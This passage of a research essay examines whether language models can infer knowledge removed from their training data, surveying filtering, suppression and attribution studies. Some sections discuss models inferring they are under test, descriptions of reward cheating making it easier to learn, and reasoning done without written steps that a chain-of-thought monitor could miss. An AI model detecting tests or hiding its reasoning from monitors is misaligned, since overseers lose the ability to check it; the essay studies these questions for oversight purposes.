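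The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the same text did not improve the filtered models' answers about hazardous biology.

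O'Brien and colleagues did not set out to test for inference, but their questions would have detected some of it, because a model gets credit for a right answer whether it memorized the fact or worked it out. Chance-level scores therefore suggest that these models had done little of either. Their slow relearning also suggests this, because a model that had inferred the facts but could not state them would probably have needed only a little fine-tuning to answer correctly.

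This evidence is limited, though, because the models were weak even for 2025 and chose their answers without reasoning in writing. A model may also have inferred a few of the answers without noticeably changing its average over about a thousand questions, and if the knowledge is dangerous, a few might matter.

One of the failed experiments is harder to interpret. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous texts to contain false information, and trained models on the results. They hoped this would reduce the models' hazardous knowledge further, but it often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models use clues in the wording of the questions. The rewritten documents may also have preserved traces of the original facts.

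Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not answer well, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful abstract. The researchers point out that anyone who could search for the abstracts could read them without the model. They add that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could use this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

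Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies such as rudeness, because precise knowledge comes from only a small share of the documents. That explanation is plausible for a detailed laboratory method, but it doesn't apply to a fact like the identity of City 50337, which thousands of documents imply without stating it.

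### Filtering single words

Explicit information often appears in documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on English web pages, but some of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

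Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their classifier labels each token by reading the text on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" can also belong to computer security. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. They were concerned that a model that still reads the medical tokens might learn something about them from the surrounding text, and cited *Connecting the Dots* among other work.

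The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how well a model predicted medical text. With the placeholder version, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted it only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with the largest model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

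Filtered models predicted medical text less well than unfiltered ones, and the gap widened as the models grew from 61 million weights to 1.8 billion. The gap should have narrowed if larger models were getting much better at inferring the missing medical knowledge from the remaining data. This is the best evidence so far against the worry that filtering fails for larger models, but even the largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards. The measure is also an average over a whole subject, so it would hardly change if a model had inferred a few particular facts.

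Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. They also note that their classifier looks for text about medicine, although the filter needs to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages may do that without containing any medical knowledge, and the classifier would not remove them.

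The researchers also deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, but it discards more useful text and makes the model worse at everything else.

### Removing a fact but leaving its surroundings

Experiments with ordinary facts come closer to testing what a model can learn from the remaining text. Researchers can first remove only the sentences that seem to state a fact, then remove more and compare the results.

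In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. They then asked it in Persian about 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. For each fact, it had to choose among five similar answers, so guessing would get about 20% right. A model with no Persian training got 26%.

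| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without a random selection of unrelated sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Removing the sentences that named both Einstein and Princeton had less than half the effect of removing every sentence that named Einstein. The last row shows that the loss of text alone was not the cause. Oji and colleagues think the model learned facts from neighbouring sentences. If one sentence is about Einstein and the next reads "He died in Princeton", a filter that checks sentences one at a time removes neither. But the two sentences together state the fact, so learning it from them does not show that the model can combine hints.

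In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) worked with whole documents from the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published that data and saved copies of the models at different points in training. The researchers identified facts that a model had learned between two saved copies, changed the documents used in between, and repeated that part of the training. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, the model's accuracy on these facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which in some runs meant more than 40% of the text.

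The model could therefore learn a fact even when no document in that stretch of training linked its two halves. But it may already have been close to knowing the fact from earlier training data, which the researchers left unchanged. Nadkarni and colleagues list this as one possible explanation. Another is that the model connected the two halves through a chain of other documents, which would be inference from implied evidence. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

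Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models from scratch. Their Wikipedia model knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts they considered. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact the model knew. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that name. A new model trained on the remaining text scored only 3.2 percentage points lower.

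That small drop understates the loss, because the new model also got some facts right that the first had got wrong. For example, a model with Warsaw removed from much of its training text is less likely to name it as the capital of other countries, and may correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Of the roughly 660 facts that the first model got right, the new one got 261, or about 40%, wrong. It still got the other 60% right, even though the researchers had removed the sentences most likely to teach them.

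Some of these answers may be educated guesses, since a person with a Polish name was probably born in Poland. Others may come from sentences that used a name the researchers had not searched for. Earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite suggests that models also carry knowledge over from related facts. How much each contributes is unknown, so the 60% is an upper limit on what the model inferred.

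The clearest case of a model learning something its training data only implied concerns grammar. In a 2024 study that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned that such phrases are acceptable, because related constructions remained. But when Sindlinger and colleagues removed four other constructions, their larger models' accuracy fell to about chance on three of them. The remaining text apparently implies some grammatical rules but not others, and the same is presumably true of facts about the world.

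*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes removal to an extreme by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before pretraining. The resulting model is meant to know no facts about particular people or places and to rely on the documents a user provides. Such a scheme has to avoid always using the same placeholder for the same city, as the city experiment did with "City 50337", because that lets the model collect evidence about the city. In that experiment, GPT-3.5 also already knew the name "Paris", which a model trained on placeholders would not have seen.

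### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering removes documents that state a fact, but a model can still infer the fact from the documents that remain. Two newer methods act on the model itself during pretraining. One of them, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step that adjusted the weights to make some of the removed text less probable.

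To measure how well this worked, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. The "unlearning" column is for a method that tries to erase the knowledge after pretraining:

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
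|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, relearning took over 20 times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone. The side effects were fairly small, though the model became somewhat worse at biology. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 novels' worth of text, and every model in the study eventually caught up.

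These figures are far below the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, mainly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model predicted medical papers well, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models knew the facts. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether DETER stops a model from inferring facts. DETER might help, because its effect spread to medical texts and exam questions that were not used in the suppression. If a model had begun to infer a fact from harmless documents, training against documents that state the fact could weaken that inference. But this training teaches the model to give a low probability to statements of the fact, and the model might still be able to use the fact without stating it.

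Shilov and colleagues tried to confine unwanted knowledge to a small share of a network's weights. Documents labelled as being about the target subject could change only those weights, which were set to zero after training. The method is meant to work even when the labelling misses some relevant text. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering became much less effective as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories. The new method's effectiveness declined more slowly, because even the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights.

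In a larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which made training on everything else about 6% slower. Restoring the knowledge then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 million for a model trained without the biology articles. They tested only text that was openly Spanish or about biology. The network might process a document that only hints at a biological fact like any other document, and training on it would then change the ordinary weights.

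### What developers disclose, and what stronger models might do

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories now use basic data filtering as a safety measure, citing reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. But O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result.

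In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of new models. This reduced the models' lead over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge and left their useful abilities intact. The models still knew something about the subject, but the result alone doesn't show whether they learned it from documents the filter missed, from general science or by inference.

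In models of up to 6.9 billion weights, filtering the training data has removed most of the knowledge that researchers tested for, and it is harder to undo than the unlearning methods that developers apply after training. A broad filter also makes it harder for a model to infer the missing facts, because it removes much of the evidence the model would need to combine. But these models were too small to show what a leading model of 2026 could infer from the same text. A model that reasons better might need fewer hints, and it would also have learned more of the general science that makes hints informative.

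Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even if very capable models could recover the missing knowledge, because such a model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject before answering, and a monitoring system could read that reasoning. This would help only if the model worked out the knowledge when a user asked for it, rather than during training, as probably happened with City 50337.

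## Which unwritten facts could a model work out, about the world and about itself?

Whether a model can recover a fact that a developer has removed depends partly on the kind of fact. Stephen King's novel *The Shining* came out in 1977, but it could have come out in another year, so a model that has never read the date cannot work it out. A model that has never read that 2.345754 is smaller than 8.754 can still get this right, because the same rules apply to all decimals. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who studied why language models make false statements, call facts like the publication date arbitrary and facts like the inequality systematic. Both examples come from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026).

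A model can infer only systematic facts from other material, but whether a fact is systematic depends on what else the model has read. In the city experiment, the researchers picked the number 50337 for Paris at random, so a model could not work out the link without the documents they wrote. Geography determined every distance in those documents, so the distances indicated which city the number stood for. The publication date of *The Shining* could become inferable in the same way, for example from a dated letter whose writer had bought the novel the week it came out.

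Some secrets are therefore much easier to protect by filtering the training data than others. A randomly chosen password usually can't be inferred from other text, so deleting every copy is enough. The conditions under which a chemical reaction works follow from the same chemistry as thousands of harmless reactions, so a model might work them out even if every description of them were deleted. But a fact can follow from known principles and still be too hard to work out. Chemists run experiments because they often cannot predict the outcome from what they already know.

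### Links that nobody had noticed

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that published research can imply a finding that no publication contains. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold, tended to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and none had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson did, and called such overlooked connections "undiscovered public knowledge". A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people with the primary form of the syndrome, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

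Researchers now call this approach literature-based discovery. In its simplest form, one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and the searcher proposes a link between A and C. This resembles the two-step questions that ask a model where someone's spouse was born, but the conclusion is much less certain. Viscous blood might accompany Raynaud's syndrome without causing the attacks, in which case thinning it would not help. The searcher also has to choose among many possible links, since "blood" alone connects fish oil to hundreds of diseases.

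In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained word embeddings on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers then ranked materials by how closely their embeddings matched that of "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. Some materials near the top had never appeared in the same abstract as that word.

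To test the method, they retrained the embeddings on abstracts published up to a chosen year and checked which materials were studied afterwards. The top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. This measures how well the embeddings predicted what researchers would study, which is only an indirect sign that a material works.

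As in the city experiment, training on each document adjusted the numbers slightly, and no document contained the conclusion. But embeddings can't answer a question in words, as GPT-3.5 could, so the researchers had to supply the word "thermoelectric" and read the answer off a ranking.

### How much is left to discover?

These cases show that a body of text can imply unstated findings, but not how many a model might find. Uzunoglu and colleagues try to measure this by counting monofacts, the statements that appear exactly once in the training data.

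The idea comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 of the species appear in the list only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 50/1,000, or 5%. The list is probably missing many species if many appear only once, and few if every species appears dozens of times. For a training set with one statement per document, the monofact rate μ is the number of statements that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. It estimates how often a new document would contain a true statement that the training set lacks.

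Kalai and Vempala had used this rate to explain false statements. A calibrated model's probabilities roughly match how often statements occur, so it must give unseen statements a total probability of about μ, because unseen truths occur about that often. But they assumed that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Under these assumptions, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, and discovery is practically impossible.

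Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements look alike. They suppose that the training data make some of them more plausible than the rest without settling whether they are true. These statements form what they call the frontier, and each has a probability between α and β of being true. If D is the expected probability that a statement generated by the model is a discovery, their two main results together say that

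α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that lie outside the frontier, where almost every statement is false. The full version adds terms for calibration error and the limited size of the training set.

Suppose that 20% of the training statements are monofacts, that frontier statements have a 10% to 50% chance of being true, and that half of the model's unseen statements lie on the frontier. Then between 1% and 10% of what the model generates should be discoveries. For each discovery, the model would also generate between one and nine false frontier statements. If all the frontier statements were likely to be true, there would be fewer false statements per discovery, but the discoveries would be less surprising.

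For an overseer, the main weakness of this result is that it gives only a total. It cannot show whether a model could recover a particular deleted fact, since that depends on whether the remaining text puts the fact on the frontier. Uzunoglu and colleagues also admit that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

They tested the central prediction, that more monofacts lead to more discoveries, on two scientific tasks. In the first, a model had to propose the exact formula of a material, given its chemical elements, some required properties and the positions of its atoms, but not which element was at each position. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a copy from September 2025. The two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, had knowledge cutoffs in mid-2024, so neither should have seen the answers.

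The researchers built training sets of equal size but with different monofact rates. For this purpose they counted combinations of elements rather than individual statements, so an example was a monofact if no other example in the set used the same combination. The results for gpt-oss-20b, with 16 tries per material, were:

| Share of training examples that are monofacts | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
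| Correct formula, with the atoms' positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Correct formula, without them | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the improvement came between 50% and 100%. It was about the same with and without the positions, so it did not come from clues in the crystal structure. Variety in the training data was not the only cause either. When the researchers fixed the number of element combinations at 5,000 in every set of 10,000 examples, sets with more monofacts still led to more discoveries.

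In the second task, a model received a DNA sequence of 200 letters and had to identify the single edit that would change the sequence's activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. Here a sequence counted as a monofact if no other sequence in the training set shared more than 150 letters with it. Discoveries again rose steadily with the monofact rate for both models.

When gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage training data three or five times instead of once, extra monofacts no longer helped, and its calibration got worse as the monofact rate rose. Monofacts from genomics tended to help with materials, but only if the model also trained on materials data. Letting the model reason for longer raised its scores, but a high monofact rate still gave an advantage.

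When the test materials came from the same database copy as the training data, discoveries and false statements both rose with the monofact rate. On the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the model's proposals were absent from the training data at every monofact rate, so their number could hardly grow. A higher rate instead made more of them correct. A proposal counted as wrong whenever its formula differed from the recorded one, so some wrong proposals might be real materials that meet the requirements.

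These discoveries also differ somewhat from naming City 50337, because each prompt contained detailed information about the material and the final models had trained on examples of written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was given the right answer when it wrote each example and was told not to mention this. The experiment therefore shows that training data affect what a model can discover, but it does not separate what the model inferred during training from what it worked out in its written reasoning.

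### Models that have read nothing recent

A model trained only on old text can serve as a broader test, because it could have anticipated events after its last document but not read about them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library.

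Both teams measured how surprising the models found short descriptions of historical events. If a model gives a text the probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, which the researchers divide by the length of the text in bytes. Luo and colleagues applied this measure to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They also asked the models whether they knew of 1,744 of the events. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed test required only the detail. In the table, the surprise figures are for the base models and the answers are from versions trained to follow instructions:

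| | talkie (text to 1930) | TypewriterLM (text to 1913) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at events before the cutoff, bits per byte | 1.138 | 1.235 |
| Surprise at events after the cutoff | 1.605 | 1.604 |
| Earlier events the model knew, strict / relaxed | 34.5% / 53.3% | 6.2% / 20.3% |
| Later events the model knew, strict / relaxed | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.6% |

For a 100-byte description, talkie's two surprise figures differ by about 47 bits. The model therefore gave a typical description of an event after 1930 a probability about a hundred trillion times lower than that of an equally long description of an earlier event.

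Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One possible explanation is that the model could partly predict the 1930s. Another is that the world of 1935 still had much the same governments, companies and technical vocabulary as that of 1930. Wording also affects such scores a good deal. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of common sense in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, fell from 48% to 41%.

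Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could program in Python, which dates from 1991. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 tries per problem. The models solved far fewer problems than similar ones trained on web pages, though larger models did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It is a systematic fact that subtraction undoes addition, and text from before 1931 contains plenty of evidence for it, but the model learned how to write it in Python from the prompt.

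A harder test would be whether such a model can arrive at an invention or theory from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Neither team reports a result of this kind.

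Such a result would be convincing only if the training data contained no later text. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks also undermine the surprise test, because text about the 1930s and 1940s would make those decades look easier to foresee.

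Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to the way library catalogues date periodicals. Catalogues often date a periodical by its first volume, so a filter that relies on that date also lets in every later volume. TypewriterLM probably learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version probably learned of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

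Later knowledge can also enter a model in other ways. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to help train talkie to hold a conversation, and after this training the 7-billion-parameter version replied in listicles.

Luo and colleagues measured only small leaks, involving seven (0.6%) of the 1,168 later events they asked TypewriterLM about. But even one volume of a physics journal from 1920 in the training data could ruin a test about relativity. The low leak rate may also partly reflect poor memory, since TypewriterLM could give the right year and a further detail for only 6.2% of the events it should have known about.

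A model trained on text up to 1913 might conceivably work out a systematic fact, such as a physical law, but it could not work out an arbitrary one, such as the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. TypewriterLM gave that date when asked, and Luo and colleagues have not yet found the document it came from. Arbitrary facts such as dates and names are therefore good evidence that later text leaked into the training data. A correct theory alone would be ambiguous, because the model could have either derived it or read it.

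### Which chatbot am I?

A model's training data may also describe the model's own situation, for example in accounts of how companies train chatbots, how they test them for dangerous behaviour and which monitoring systems they use. A model that matched such an account to its current conversation could conclude that it was being tested. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

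*Out-of-Context Abduction* tests a simple version of this inference, in which a model uses examples of its own behaviour to work out which of several chatbots it is. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson used three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, which described its behaviour but gave no examples. They then gave the models conversations in which the replies, presented as the models' own, followed one chatbot's pattern, and asked the models for their name and how they behave.

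GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84% of the time after at least one reply in German. This raised the odds in favour of Pangolin from about 1 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which is evidence of an inference, though a weak one given that only Pangolin speaks German. GPT-4o failed to recognize the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies. GPT-4o mini recognized none of the three.

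GPT-4o was better at describing the behaviour than at giving the name. The descriptions are a weaker result, because the model could base them on the replies in the prompt, while giving the name required something from its training.

In a second experiment, the researchers used seven rounds of training to make GPT-4o behave like Axolotl. The share of words beginning with a vowel in the training examples rose from between 30% and 40% in the first round to above 90% in the last. A model that had previously learned the chatbots' descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a model that hadn't learned them needed all seven to reach that level. The descriptions had apparently made the behaviour easier to train, even though the examples never mentioned Axolotl.

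This might matter for safety because the data for real models include descriptions of how a model can earn high rewards in training without doing what its developers want. Imran and colleagues ask whether such descriptions could make this kind of cheating easier to learn.

It is less clear that the model inferred which chatbot it was becoming. It called itself Axolotl more often up to the second round, then less and less often, apart from one brief rise. From the sixth round onward, it used the name less than it had before the training began. The researchers think it may have forgotten the descriptions as it trained on other text.

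They suggest two explanations for the successes. The model may first infer the behaviour from the examples and then recall which chatbot behaves that way. Alternatively, training may have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal representations that German text activates both. Asking "Are you named after an amphibian?" could help distinguish the two, because association alone would not provide the extra step of working out that an axolotl is an amphibian and a pangolin is not.

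In this experiment, the model had to choose among three chatbots whose descriptions it had just studied, and each chatbot had one obvious habit. A deployed model would have to find the relevant descriptions among all its training data and match them with much subtler evidence. Some facts about a model are arbitrary, such as the name its developer chooses, and the model can only guess its name unless a document or prompt states it. A model can more easily infer whether a conversation is a test, because tests tend to differ from ordinary use in ways that documents about testing describe.

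A developer could not easily prevent this by keeping certain words out of the prompt. In the earlier Pangolin experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the model could apply what it had learned only if the prompt named the company that made the chatbot. In abduction, the model can infer the right description from the evidence without that cue.

### Longer reasoning without written steps

What a model can work out from the facts it knows also depends on how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. In his study of newer models, Greenblatt measured this with questions that chain well-known facts together and that the model had to answer immediately. One question was on what day of the month the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in "1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum" was born. The atomic number is 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on the 7th of November.

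Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the older GPT-4. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt warns that Gemini's scores could be too high, because he could not switch off its reasoning and had to use a workaround.

Gemini did better when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, it correctly answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the model can apparently use the computation it performs at each number to work on the question.

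The sharp drop at four steps suggests the length of the chain is a problem in itself. If a fourth step had reduced the score by the same proportion as the third, Gemini would still have got about 19% right. Models also did better at adding several facts together, which they can look up in parallel, than at questions where each fact depended on the one before.

According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working. The problems would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute and accompany its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

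GPT-3.5's failure with the documents in its prompt suggested that it had identified City 50337 during training. A newer model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning might instead identify the city while answering. It would still have to recall the evidence from its weights, and the failures that Balesni and colleagues found with pairs of invented facts suggest that this may be the harder part. Greenblatt used only facts that models know well from pretraining, and a mathematics problem supplies its premises in the prompt, so neither test shows whether newer models can combine obscure evidence scattered through their training data.

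### Deriving a fact on demand

A model that reasons in writing can go much further. While Uzunoglu and colleagues were preparing their paper, AI models contributed to two major mathematical results. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a transformation defined by polynomials (sums of terms such as 3x²y) changes all volumes by the same nonzero factor, another set of polynomials can reverse it. In September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in which a three-dimensional flow breaks down after a finite time.

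These are systematic facts in the strictest sense, because they follow from definitions that appear in many textbooks. No training document could have stated the counterexample before anyone had found it. The counterexample is much easier to check than to find, because anyone with the formulas can calculate that the volume factor is constant and that two different starting points end up in the same place. The transformation therefore cannot be reversed.

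A model needs documents that hint at the identity of City 50337 to work it out, but it doesn't need such hints to find a counterexample in algebra. If a user supplied the problem, a sufficiently capable model could construct a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture even if every discussion of the conjecture had been removed from its training data.

Long derivations are easier to oversee because they usually leave a written record. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction. The model can return a result from the last layer to the first only by writing it out and reading it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through text.

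The text may still leave out some of the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) starts from two observations that seem to conflict: a model's internal state can reflect some of the later reasoning before the model writes it, yet written steps remain crucial for problems that combine several parts. The unwritten part may also be growing. If GPT-6 Astra can solve a 40-minute problem without written steps, a monitor that relies on the chain of thought could miss a derivation of that length that it might have caught in an earlier model.

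## Can the training data show what a model has learned?

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model works out without writing it down. The training data are all in writing, so an overseer might hope that they show what the model knows, or at least what it was exposed to.

The weak form is true if the developer has kept complete records, though searching them can be hard. Luo and colleagues have yet to trace one of TypewriterLM's leaks, even though they assembled its training data themselves.

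The training data can't show exactly what a model has learned. Models fail to learn much of what they read, as TypewriterLM's poor memory for events before its cutoff showed. They also learn things that no document states, such as the identity of City 50337. An overseer can find out what a model failed to learn by asking it about what the data contain. Finding facts it learned that were never stated is harder, because the overseer doesn't know what to ask about.

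### What one coin flip is worth

The Coins task shows how little a single document can reveal. Suppose a reviewer has the 1,500 reports about one coin and wants to know whether its bias towards heads is 0.8 or 0.7. A convenient way to keep score is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of 0.8 divided by the probability of 0.7. Each flip adds a fixed amount to it:

- a head adds ln(0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.13;
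- a tail adds ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.41.

A reviewer who starts at 50% and reads about one head should move to 53%. After one tail instead, the reviewer should move to 40%. If the bias really is 0.8, the average gain per flip is

0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026

That is very little evidence, and one report in five favors the wrong answer. After 122 flips, the number needed to be right 90% of the time, the evidence totals about 3.1 on average, which corresponds to odds of 23 to 1. After all 1,500 flips, it averages about 39, and the odds are more than 10¹⁶ to 1.

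A reviewer who checks the reports one at a time will therefore pass them all. Removing a hundred at random would make little difference, since the other 1,400 would still be enough to answer the question.

But the reviewer could find the bias by counting heads in a spreadsheet, and someone with a globe could work out where City 50337 is. The data contain the answer, and a person can extract it if they know the question and have the background knowledge. In the calculation above, we could add up the evidence only because we had already chosen two biases to compare. With hundreds of millions of documents on all kinds of subjects, nobody can list every question they implicitly answer.

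### Working backwards from an answer

Training-data attribution starts from the other end. It takes something a model has said and estimates how much each training document contributed to it. The obvious method is to remove one document, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would take one training run per document. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

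score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms are as follows:

- z is a training document, and q is a query, such as a question about City 50337 together with the answer "Paris".
- L is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable.
- ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are gradients. Each gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.
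- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the other documents hold the model's weights firmly in place.

The score is positive if learning z also made the answer in q more probable. Dividing the score by the number of training documents estimates how much higher the loss on q would have been if the developer had left z out. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

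Even a perfect version of this formula can miss evidence that is spread thinly across many documents. If one document about City 50337 had been missing, thousands of others would still have implied that the city was Paris, so the correct score for each document is close to zero.

The small model of training from earlier shows how bad this could be. In that model, each relevant document's shared push towards Paris was only about a third as strong as its typical random push along the same direction. If we leave out H and measure scores along that direction, a relevant document outranks an irrelevant one only 59% of the time. Suppose 5,000 relevant documents are hidden among 5 million, and the irrelevant ones give random pushes of the same size. If the random pushes follow a bell curve, the 5,000 highest-scoring documents include only about 14 of the relevant ones, compared with 5 by chance.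 But the relevant documents' scores add up to far more than those of 5,000 random documents, so an auditor who knew which documents to add up would almost certainly notice the effect.

### Scoring groups and concepts

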